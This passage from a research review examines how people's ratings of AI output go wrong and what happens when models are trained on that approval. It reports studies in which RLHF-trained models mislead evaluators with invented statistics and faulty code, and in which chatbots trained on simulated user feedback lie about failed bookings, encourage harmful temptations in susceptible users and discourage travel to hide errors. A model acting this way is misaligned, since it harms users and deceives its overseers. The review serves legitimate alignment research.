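The developers' average forecast was equivalent to AI cutting a 100-minute task to 76 minutes. After the study, they believed AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, when it had actually increased the time to 119. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine learning specialists 62. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent, but even a 2 per cent slowdown contradicts all these forecasts.

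The developers made almost the same mistake after the work as before it. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is a real benefit and could easily feel like saved time.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. These developers knew their large, mature projects unusually well, which left AI less room to help. The finding of a slowdown may also be out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, using ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent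 more).

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the people who expected most from AI often refused to work without it. Some stayed out of the study, and 30 to 50 per cent of the participants held back some of their tasks. METR believes that AI probably speeds up developers now, and by more than its figures suggest. Developers who now expect AI to speed up their work may therefore be right, but the 2025 trial still shows that beliefs about AI help can differ widely from the measured effect.

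People now report much larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. The two estimates can differ because AI can quickly build things that would have taken a person much longer but that a project hardly needs. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The survey did not measure anyone's output, and the 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that has compared belief with measurement for the same people.

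An exam can reveal an error that students do not notice while practising. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All then took an exam without AI.

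During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI. In the exam, they scored 17 per cent lower, yet they did not think they had learned less or done worse. Students with the hint version did about as well in the exam as those without AI, but believed they had done better. The trial randomised whole classes, so it is good evidence that the ordinary chatbot caused the lower exam scores, at least in this school and with this model. Students who used the ordinary chatbot would probably have rated it well if asked after practice.

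### Why delayed effects are hard to foresee

People struggle with delayed effects even in simple systems without AI. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman analysed a game in which four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week, each player orders beer from the next one up the chain, but the beer takes weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed but not delivered costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, but only the retailer sees this demand.

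Teams spent about $2,000 on average, compared with about $200 under a well-tuned ordering rule. When their stock ran low, players ordered more, gave too little weight to the beer already on its way, and then ordered more again. When it all arrived, they had far too much. Many blamed wild swings in customer demand, although demand had changed only once.

The players saw every delivery and cost, but they did not connect them with orders they had placed weeks earlier. Someone who approves a coding agent's shortcut in March could likewise blame the bug it causes in June on a colleague's recent change. The evaluator would then not learn to rate shortcuts lower, even after a bad outcome.

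An evaluator can also foresee an event correctly and misjudge how it will feel. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reviews evidence that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. In a study by Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues, young academics expected that failing to get a permanent post would make them less happy for years. Former colleagues who had failed to get one were about as happy as those who had succeeded. The study compared one group's predictions with another group's happiness, so it can't show how wrong any one academic was.

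Wilson and Gilbert give two main reasons why people overestimate how much an event will affect their feelings. People focus too much on the event and forget what else will be happening in their lives, and they don't realise how quickly they will make sense of what happened and get used to it. The shopper might therefore overestimate the pleasure of an 8K television even if the chatbot has told him the truth. The same error could affect how people rate personal advice and companionship.

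### Where people forecast well

The developers in the 2025 trial were wrong about AI but fairly good at judging their own tasks. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They had made an average of 1,500 changes to the projects they were working on, so they had seen how long such work takes. They had far less experience with AI tools, and fewer than half had used Cursor, the code editor most of them used in the trial, before it began.

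The experts who scored research ideas were right on average about the human proposals, at least for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. They may have learned from experience how much to expect from a human proposal that reads well. An AI proposal can read just as well even when the idea is weaker, and the experts had seen few AI proposals tested. This is only a guess, but it would explain why their errors were so much larger for the AI ideas.

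Skill helps too. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although the groups had only six and seven people. How thoroughly people thought they had checked was a better guide to whether they had fixed a fault than their confidence was. Of the 16 participants who fixed one hidden fault and missed another, ten said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they succeeded, and one said the opposite.

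None of these researchers trained an AI on the judgements they collected, so these are errors that training could exploit. Overestimating all AI tools equally would do little harm, but the reviewers of research ideas overrated one kind of idea much more than the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned partly from human approval, which may be one reason its proposals looked better than they were.

When participants judged agents' plans, 89 per cent trusted a currency plan that always failed, and 87 per cent trusted a flight plan that almost always worked. Training an agent only on such approval would do little to teach it to make plans that work.

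## Ratings in the moment and effects weeks later

When people ask a chatbot whether to leave a job or how to answer an angry sister, the conversation may not visibly affect their mood, habits or friendships until weeks after they have rated it. Several recent trials have followed people for weeks. Most compare one kind of AI conversation with another, so they can show whether the kind people like more also does them more good.

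### First impressions

Developers can make a chatbot warm or businesslike, and users notice at once. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how long a warm chatbot's appeal lasts. They call a model relationship-seeking if it jokes, shows a personality, simulates emotion, claims to have had life experiences, gradually confides in the user and acts as if it were invested in them.

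To vary this behaviour, the researchers worked on the insides of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model. As the model processes text, it turns the words into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, another list of numbers, which pushes the activations in the direction that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour. While the model writes, the computer adds a multiple of this vector:

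steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

With λ at 0 the model behaves as usual. At 1 it is at its warmest and most sociable, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Kirk and colleagues used five settings in this range. Written instructions could also have made the model friendlier, but a user can override instructions more easily than a steering vector, and λ can be adjusted much more finely. In a check with 297 people, the model's relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and its text stayed about as coherent.

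In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to a setting, to conversations about either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and to a model that either could or could not remember earlier chats. After each conversation they rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

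In the first session, the relationship-seeking models led the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points on engagingness. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19. So about half of the change came from people underrating the relationship-avoiding models at first. Helpfulness ratings differed by an average of only 0.2 points (confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3), with no clear change over the month.

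Someone who calls a chatbot engaging on the first day is describing the conversation he has just had, so he isn't mistaken. His rating becomes a forecast when a developer uses it to choose the model that people will talk to for months. As a forecast, the first-session ratings exaggerated the warm models' eventual lead almost threefold. A developer who asked the same question four weeks later would still have favoured the warm models, but less strongly.

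People liked moderate warmth best, at a λ of about 0.5, and disliked more. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking, with the median 2025 model at about 0.28 on the same scale. They suspect that training on preferences from single interactions contributed to this trend. That is plausible, but their trial did not train any model on the ratings.

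Agreement also appeals to people quickly. In one of five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One version supported their views, one stayed neutral and one questioned their reasoning. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Those who picked it often said that it understood them best. They were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, so most of them probably preferred the conversation for other reasons and weren't misjudging the advice.

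Developers may not be able to avoid the problem by asking about helpfulness instead of enjoyment, although the results for relationship-seeking models suggest they could. In a longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to the sycophantic version consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than people who talked to the other versions did. Perhaps being agreed with feels more like help than a joke or a friendly tone does.

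How people rate an AI also depends partly on whether they wanted to talk to one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them a partner at random. The analysis covered 944 people, who each had a five-minute text conversation. Those who preferred an AI and got one rated it well above the human listeners for empathy and enjoyment. Those who preferred a person but got an AI did not, although they too were somewhat more satisfied than people with a human partner.

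A language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathic in both groups, so the difference in approval seems to have come from what people wanted beforehand. An emotional support app collects most of its ratings from people who chose to open it, and those ratings may be a poor measure of how well it would serve someone who turned to it because no friend was awake.

### The following weeks

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the four weeks. Right after each conversation, people with relationship-seeking models felt a little better than people with relationship-avoiding ones, though this advantage also shrank. By the end of the month, the type of model had made no detectable difference to their emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or their social health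 (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small effects.

People who spent the month discussing emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, even though they had found their first conversations more engaging. To see whether the emotional conversations had done harm or only lacked a benefit that the policy conversations had, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, at the start of the month. The policy group had done better than these people and the emotional group about the same, which suggests a missed benefit. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one, so any general difference between the volunteers would shift both comparisons.

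A sycophantic model may do harm outside the conversation. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 US adults to one of the three versions of GPT-4o or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks on topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After each session, people with the sycophantic version felt more understood, in a better mood, and more inclined to act on the advice than people with the other versions.

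They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people with the neutral version. They spent about as much time with others as before. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. There was no clear difference between the two versions on other measures, such as intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people, and general mood did not suffer.

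Ibrahim and colleagues think an agreeable chatbot makes time with friends less satisfying because people compare the two. Participants who used the neutral version felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.13 points. In a separate study of 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that being understood by a friend, relative or partner would take more effort, and to feel that they had talked the problem over enough. Nobody recorded how any later talks with friends went.

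If this account is right, the chatbot's rating never reflects the harm. A user might give the conversation five stars on Tuesday and find a friend rather tiring on Saturday. Like the players in the beer game, he has little reason to connect the two.

Advice can also affect people by changing what they do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, ran a trial with 2,302 UK adults. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the advice group said they had followed its advice, and 59.5 per cent of the control group said they had followed its suggestions about hobbies.

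People followed weighty advice about as often as trivial advice. When the problem itself was very serious, 62 per cent said they had done what the AI suggested. They may be somewhat critical, since *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. But GPT-4o usually gives reasons that sound good.

Right after the conversation, the advice group had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on a problem. At the follow-up the two groups were level. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that personal advice from a chatbot had no measurable psychological advantage over a chat about hobbies.

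The advice may still have been useful. Career advice, for example, might take a year to help, or might raise someone's income without improving his mood, and a measure of general well-being after three weeks could miss both effects. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't rule out that both kinds of conversation helped a little. It rightly filtered out replies that looked harmful, so it can't show what happens when people follow bad advice.

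One trial had more encouraging results. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some of 486 students at three US colleges an app called Flourish and put the rest on a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks how users feel, talks with them briefly and suggests something to do, such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their resilience and sense of belonging also improved more, and their loneliness fell faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change noticeably.

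The benefits lasted through six weeks of use, and the groups differed more in positive feelings at week six than at week four. The trial ended then, so it doesn't show whether the benefits would continue after people stopped using the app. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares. The differences in trend between the groups were small, and none would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes tested.

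Even so, the students both approved of the app and showed a measured benefit. Asked what using it was like, 58 per cent mentioned better well-being unprompted. One possible explanation is that the app sends people towards others instead of keeping them in conversation. Another is that the comparison group was on a waiting list and got nothing, whereas the control groups in the other trials mostly talked to an AI as well, and simply taking part in something can make people's answers more positive. Giving a third group an ordinary chatbot would help to separate the two explanations.

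### Thumbs-up in ordinary use

In a trial, the researchers decide what people talk about and for how long. Sharma and colleagues instead examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The team looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

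A chat log seldom reveals what someone truly values or what he did afterwards, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning the chance that a conversation creates for this to happen. They distinguish three forms:

- Reality distortion potential: the AI could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that his colleagues are plotting against him.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking whether his partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
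- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions that involve his values, for example by letting the AI write the message that ends a relationship.

A high score does not mean that harm occurred. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's power over a patient, which most doctors use well.

After a smaller model set aside irrelevant conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common severe form, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

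To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers graded over 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. This held for each of the three forms and was consistent across subjects.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. Some users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and most still held these beliefs when the conversation ended. These conversations also had more thumbs-up than the baseline. Other users had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and come back upset, and some wrote "It wasn't me." Conversations in which users had acted against their values had far fewer thumbs-up than the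 baseline.

This is imperfect evidence that users disapproved because they discovered the bad result before rating, and approved because they never discovered it. The researchers identified many of the distorted actions from users' expressions of regret, and someone who has just written that he regrets a message is unlikely to click thumbs-up. They could also see regret only if the user returned to the same conversation, so a user who sent the message, lost a friend and never came back would appear satisfied.

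The comparison with the baseline also has limits. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user may be approving of thirty good replies and ignoring one bad one. The data also contain no ratings of alternative replies, so they can't show that training on them would favour the worse reply. A man who wants to hear that his ex-wife is a narcissist might have given a thumbs-up to a gentler and more careful answer too. People who seek reassurance may also rate more generously, and most users never rate anything.

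### Does the reward model share the users' taste?

Even if users favour such replies, a reward model also trained on other data might not reward them. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a disempowering reply, for instance by asking the AI to confirm a claim or make a decision. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from samples of increasing size.

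If the reward model gave disempowering replies higher scores than other replies, they should win more often as the number of drafts grows, and less often if it gave them lower scores. Instead, their share stays close to where the language model started. By this test, the reward model doesn't reward disempowerment in the way that raw thumbs-up might, but choosing the highest-scoring reply from more drafts doesn't get rid of it either.

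The model that graded the replies sometimes gave different verdicts on near-identical answers, which would hide a small effect in either direction. The prompts were artificial, and picking the best of 32 drafts is mild optimisation compared with a full training run. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every bias in users' ratings carries over into a trained model. Developers who use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly in the reward, as OpenAI did for its withdrawn GPT-4o update, have less protection against these biases.

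### Which judgement should count

The shopper's later judgement of the television is plainly better, because he now knows whether the set has 8K and owning it has not changed what he wanted. With personal advice or companionship, the user may still not know the relevant facts later, and the experience may have changed what they want.

A later judge may still not know how things would have gone otherwise, which is the fact that matters most. Luettgau and colleagues asked people at the follow-up whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was the same in the control group, which had received suggestions about hobbies, so it is weak evidence that the advice itself helped. People who feel better after doing something tend to credit it, and people who are ready to make changes may be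 more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The users who still believed in their conspiracies had also had time to reflect.

Use can also change what people want. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, mostly in the last week, and averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. People's sense that the AI understood them declined. At the end of the trial, those with relationship-seeking models scored about 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. Among people who had talked to the AI only once, the type of model had no clear effect a month later.

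The researchers use a distinction from addiction psychology between liking something and wanting it. About 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The participants were ordinary people whose responses were fairly mild, and the researchers do not claim to have found addiction.

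Talking to an AI for a few minutes may be enough to shift people's preferences, at least briefly. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70.1 per cent of participants who had talked to an AI for five minutes said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Some participants who had originally asked for a human also preferred an AI after talking to one. Participants were asked straight after the conversation, so the effect might have worn off by the next day. But in a 28-day trial with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily, and their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans when the conversations were personal.

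Some of this is ordinary learning. People who had wanted a human listener expected little support from an AI, got more than they expected and changed their minds, so their later choice was better informed than their first. Learning is a less convincing explanation when someone wants the chatbot more but enjoys it less, feels less understood by it and is no healthier. Even then, they might value the company for its own sake, and questionnaires about loneliness and depression don't measure everything that makes a life go well.

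The idea of a forecast error assumes a single, fixed scale of what is good for a person. Suppose a man at first values an evening with friends at 3 and an evening with a chatbot at 1. After a month of nightly conversations with the chatbot, he values them at 2 and 3, so he stays at home. Each evening at home is 2 points worse than going out on his old scale, but 1 point better on his new one. He may know all the facts both times. If a developer asks him at the end of the month, he will approve, and training on that answer would reward the AI for changing what he values.

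Waiting longer before asking for a rating gives the user more information about the results, but it also gives the AI more time to influence the user.

A developer could defer to the judgment people make before they use a model, by telling new users how a month with each model tends to affect people and asking which they would choose. This guards against an AI that changes users so that they approve of it, but it gives too little weight to what people learn from experience. A lonely person who has never confided in anyone may be unable to judge beforehand how much he would value it.

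Sharma and colleagues appeal instead to a person's deeper values, the principles that guide him across many situations, and hold that each person must discover these for himself. This fits many cases of regret, where a message that seemed right when it was sent conflicts with values the sender has held for years. It helps less with people who are content to let an AI decide. Sharma and colleagues concede that high ratings for disempowering conversations could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and if someone, on reflection, would rather not make his own decisions, it is awkward to overrule him in the name of his autonomy.

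The later judgement deserves most weight when the user has learned something the AI didn't tell him and using the AI is unlikely to have changed his standards. A failed repair or a wrong train time meets both conditions. Companionship often meets neither, so there it makes sense to rely more on comparisons between randomly assigned groups, including one with little or no contact with the AI. Asking each user again after a month doesn't provide that comparison, which is a problem for any plan to use follow-up surveys as a training signal.

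## Training experiments in which approval rose and results worsened

When a user overrates a chatbot's advice, the mistake mainly affects that user unless a developer trains on the rating. To study the effects of such training, researchers have to reward a model for approval and check its work against a standard that approval can't influence, such as an answer key. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which they present as the first systematic study of the problem.

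### Convincing answers and faulty programs

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a model reads a passage, picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Three to five people, reading without a time limit, had already determined the right answers. In the other task, the model writes a Python program to solve a difficult puzzle. The program counts as correct if it passes all the puzzle's official tests, which average 34 per puzzle.

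Human verdicts are too expensive to collect throughout training, so the researchers used cheaper substitutes. For questions, they tried two reward models. The task-specific reward came from a model trained on people's verdicts on this kind of answer and argument, and the general reward came from a model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

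The two-test reward resembles how people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49). The correlation with the reward was almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

After the model was trained, 35 people judged answers and ten students judged programs, from a sample of 250 items per task. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and those judging programs could write and run tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

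| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly changed, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so people judging the model trained with the task-specific reward did worse than chance. The bottom row covers only items that both models got wrong, so it compares how convincing each model's wrong answers were.

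Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors on the trained model's work, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The evaluators also don't seem to have tried less hard on that work. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The evaluators' comments help explain how the trained models misled them. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments consistently supported its choice, quoted the passage selectively or included invented statistics that sounded authoritative.

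The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One did so while passing only 26.8 per cent of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their tests instead of following the code.

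These evaluators misjudged output with the passage or code in front of them, and the correct verdict did not depend on anything that happened later. The study is therefore evidence about faults that are hard to check, and only indirect evidence about advice whose effects take weeks to appear.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness and had people judge 160 of the 250 items again. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People's tendency to approve wrong outputs increased much less than before. On questions, the model's explanations were often unconvincing because the reward depended only on the answer, and many evaluators said they were unsure. On programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that the fallible rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the harm.

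The evaluators had three minutes, but an average passage would take about a quarter of an hour to read. The time limit alone can't explain why they did worse with the trained model's answers, because they had the same three minutes for the untrained model's. Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback companies collect comes from untrained people who spend about a minute on it. However, they didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so the study doesn't show how much a longer limit would help.

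They also tried to catch the faulty programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The method had detected sabotage almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code. On the model trained with the two-test reward, it did little better than guessing. Perhaps that model's activations contain no sign of deception because nobody had trained it to deceive.

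### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the question-answering experiment and found problems in its code that weaken its result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive to mislead people is in ordinary RLHF, though they do not dispute that training on approval creates this incentive.

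During training, the reward model scored each answer and argument without seeing the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model writing the answers also saw little of the passage, because the code cut the text to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and it classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question.

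The model's accuracy was about 52 per cent before training and 50 per cent after. Guessing between two answers would give 50 per cent, so the model was mostly guessing. In the replication, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up for the general reward. They gave the full passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance.

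They conclude that reward hacking had disappeared even in this last test, but their definition requires accuracy to fall while reward rises, so it excludes a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays near chance. The large gain from restoring the text is more informative, and it fits the case of the shopper, who was misled because he couldn't see the listing.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because human evaluators in realistic settings also have limited information. This is a reasonable defence for the reward model, since a hurried person does judge an argument without checking most of the text. It is less convincing for the model that has to answer the question, because that model could improve its reward only by arguing better. Their paper didn't mention either restriction, and many readers would have taken the set-up for ordinary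 RLHF.

The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward. The finding that people judged the trained models' work less accurately therefore still holds, but the experiment no longer shows that ordinary training on long texts would produce such models. The criticism weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect. However, the programming result comes from only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

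*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in what models write. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of replies received the top rating of 5, which the paper describes as a 48 per cent increase. In its Marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) all became more common. Satisfaction and misleading language can therefore rise together, but these results don't measure how often the language led anyone to a worse decision.

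### Models trained on simulated users

Carroll had earlier helped to lead an experiment on feedback from users instead of paid evaluators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, trained the model on both and started again. They used four settings:

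- In therapy talk, a user describes a temptation such as drinking, gambling or violence, and approves if the chatbot supports it.
- In booking assistance, the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentions it.
- In action advice, a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rates later messages after acting on the advice.
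- In political questions, a user's wording reveals his opinion, and he approves of agreement.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage users' temptations and agree with their political views, however extreme. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. When it advised users on an action, it left out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful action. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, over three times as many as the Llama model.

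The users made different mistakes in these settings. In booking assistance, they were wrong about their present situation, since they believed they had a ticket. The harm would come later, perhaps at the airport, when their rating was already in the training data. In therapy talk, the user could read the whole reply but approved of encouragement that would probably hurt him. In action advice, the researchers made harmful actions feel good at first, so even users who gave their rating after acting did so before they felt the harm. The researchers call this setup unrealistic for users in general. Users may approve of political agreement simply because they enjoy it, without predicting its consequences.

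Not every user would reward a therapist for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in therapy conversations into susceptible ones, who approved of such replies, and others, who did not. The chatbot saw a short description of each user, including their character. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of susceptible users fell, and the chatbot did not need to be told outright that a user was gullible.

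Training can encourage harmful replies even if few users approve of them. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful reply gains half a point of approval from each of them but loses half a point from anyone else. Giving it to everyone changes average approval by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48, so training would discourage it. Giving it only to the susceptible users changes the average by +0.01, a small gain with no loss to offset it, so training would encourage it. In principle, this works for any share of susceptible users, provided the model can recognise them and training includes enough of them.

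A model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common enough among evaluators to raise its average rating. Users reveal much more about themselves, and a chatbot with access to earlier conversations has even more information about them.

### Safeguards that failed in the simulation

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety data into the training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when safety data made up as much as 75 per cent of the mix. It did improve the model's scores on public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

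The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that kept vetoed conversations as bad examples. Vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best, and their benefits didn't always add up when they were combined. In the therapy conversations, the filter removed much of the worst material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that had passed.

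In booking assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than the lie, because a user who was lied to will eventually discover that they have no ticket, while one who has decided to stay at home may never suspect that the booking failed.

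Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when all the simulated users gave exploitable ratings. When only 2 per cent of therapy users gave such ratings, the trained model's scores were the same as the original's. General tests seldom contain the cues that trigger the behaviour learned in training. A developer could look for it in conversations like those used in training, but outsiders rarely have access to them, and the judging model missed many of the subtler cases.

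The researchers also let one trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. This reasoning almost never led the model to drop harmful advice. Usually it justified the advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply, so this isn't good evidence of intent. But a developer who read the reasoning could be reassured by an excuse that sounded sincere.

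### What simulated users can establish

The simulation shows that a simple training method can teach a model harmful ways to win approval if some ratings favour them. The model almost never behaved this way before training, and nobody had to write examples of manipulation for it to copy. The simulation also let the researchers change the share of susceptible users and repeat the training, which would be slow and unethical with real people in distress.

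The researchers decided how the susceptible users would respond, so they assumed, rather than found, that such users approve of encouragement to drink. The 2 per cent figure is also not an estimate of how many people are like this. Thumbs-up rates in ordinary Claude conversations make it plausible that some people are, but they don't show how often those people would prefer the harmful reply to a careful one.

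Simulated users can't suffer real consequences, such as a smoker falling ill, so in most settings the evidence of harm is GPT-4o-mini's opinion of the chatbot's reply. That opinion is good enough evidence when the chatbot recommends theft, but weaker evidence when the persuasion is gentle. The same model also supplied the vetoes, so harm that it failed to recognise could get past them and go uncounted in the results. The vetoes may therefore have worked even less well than the figures suggest.

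Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, where a chatbot could influence a user gradually. The training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two turns. The researchers expect better methods to change this, but they haven't shown it experimentally.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

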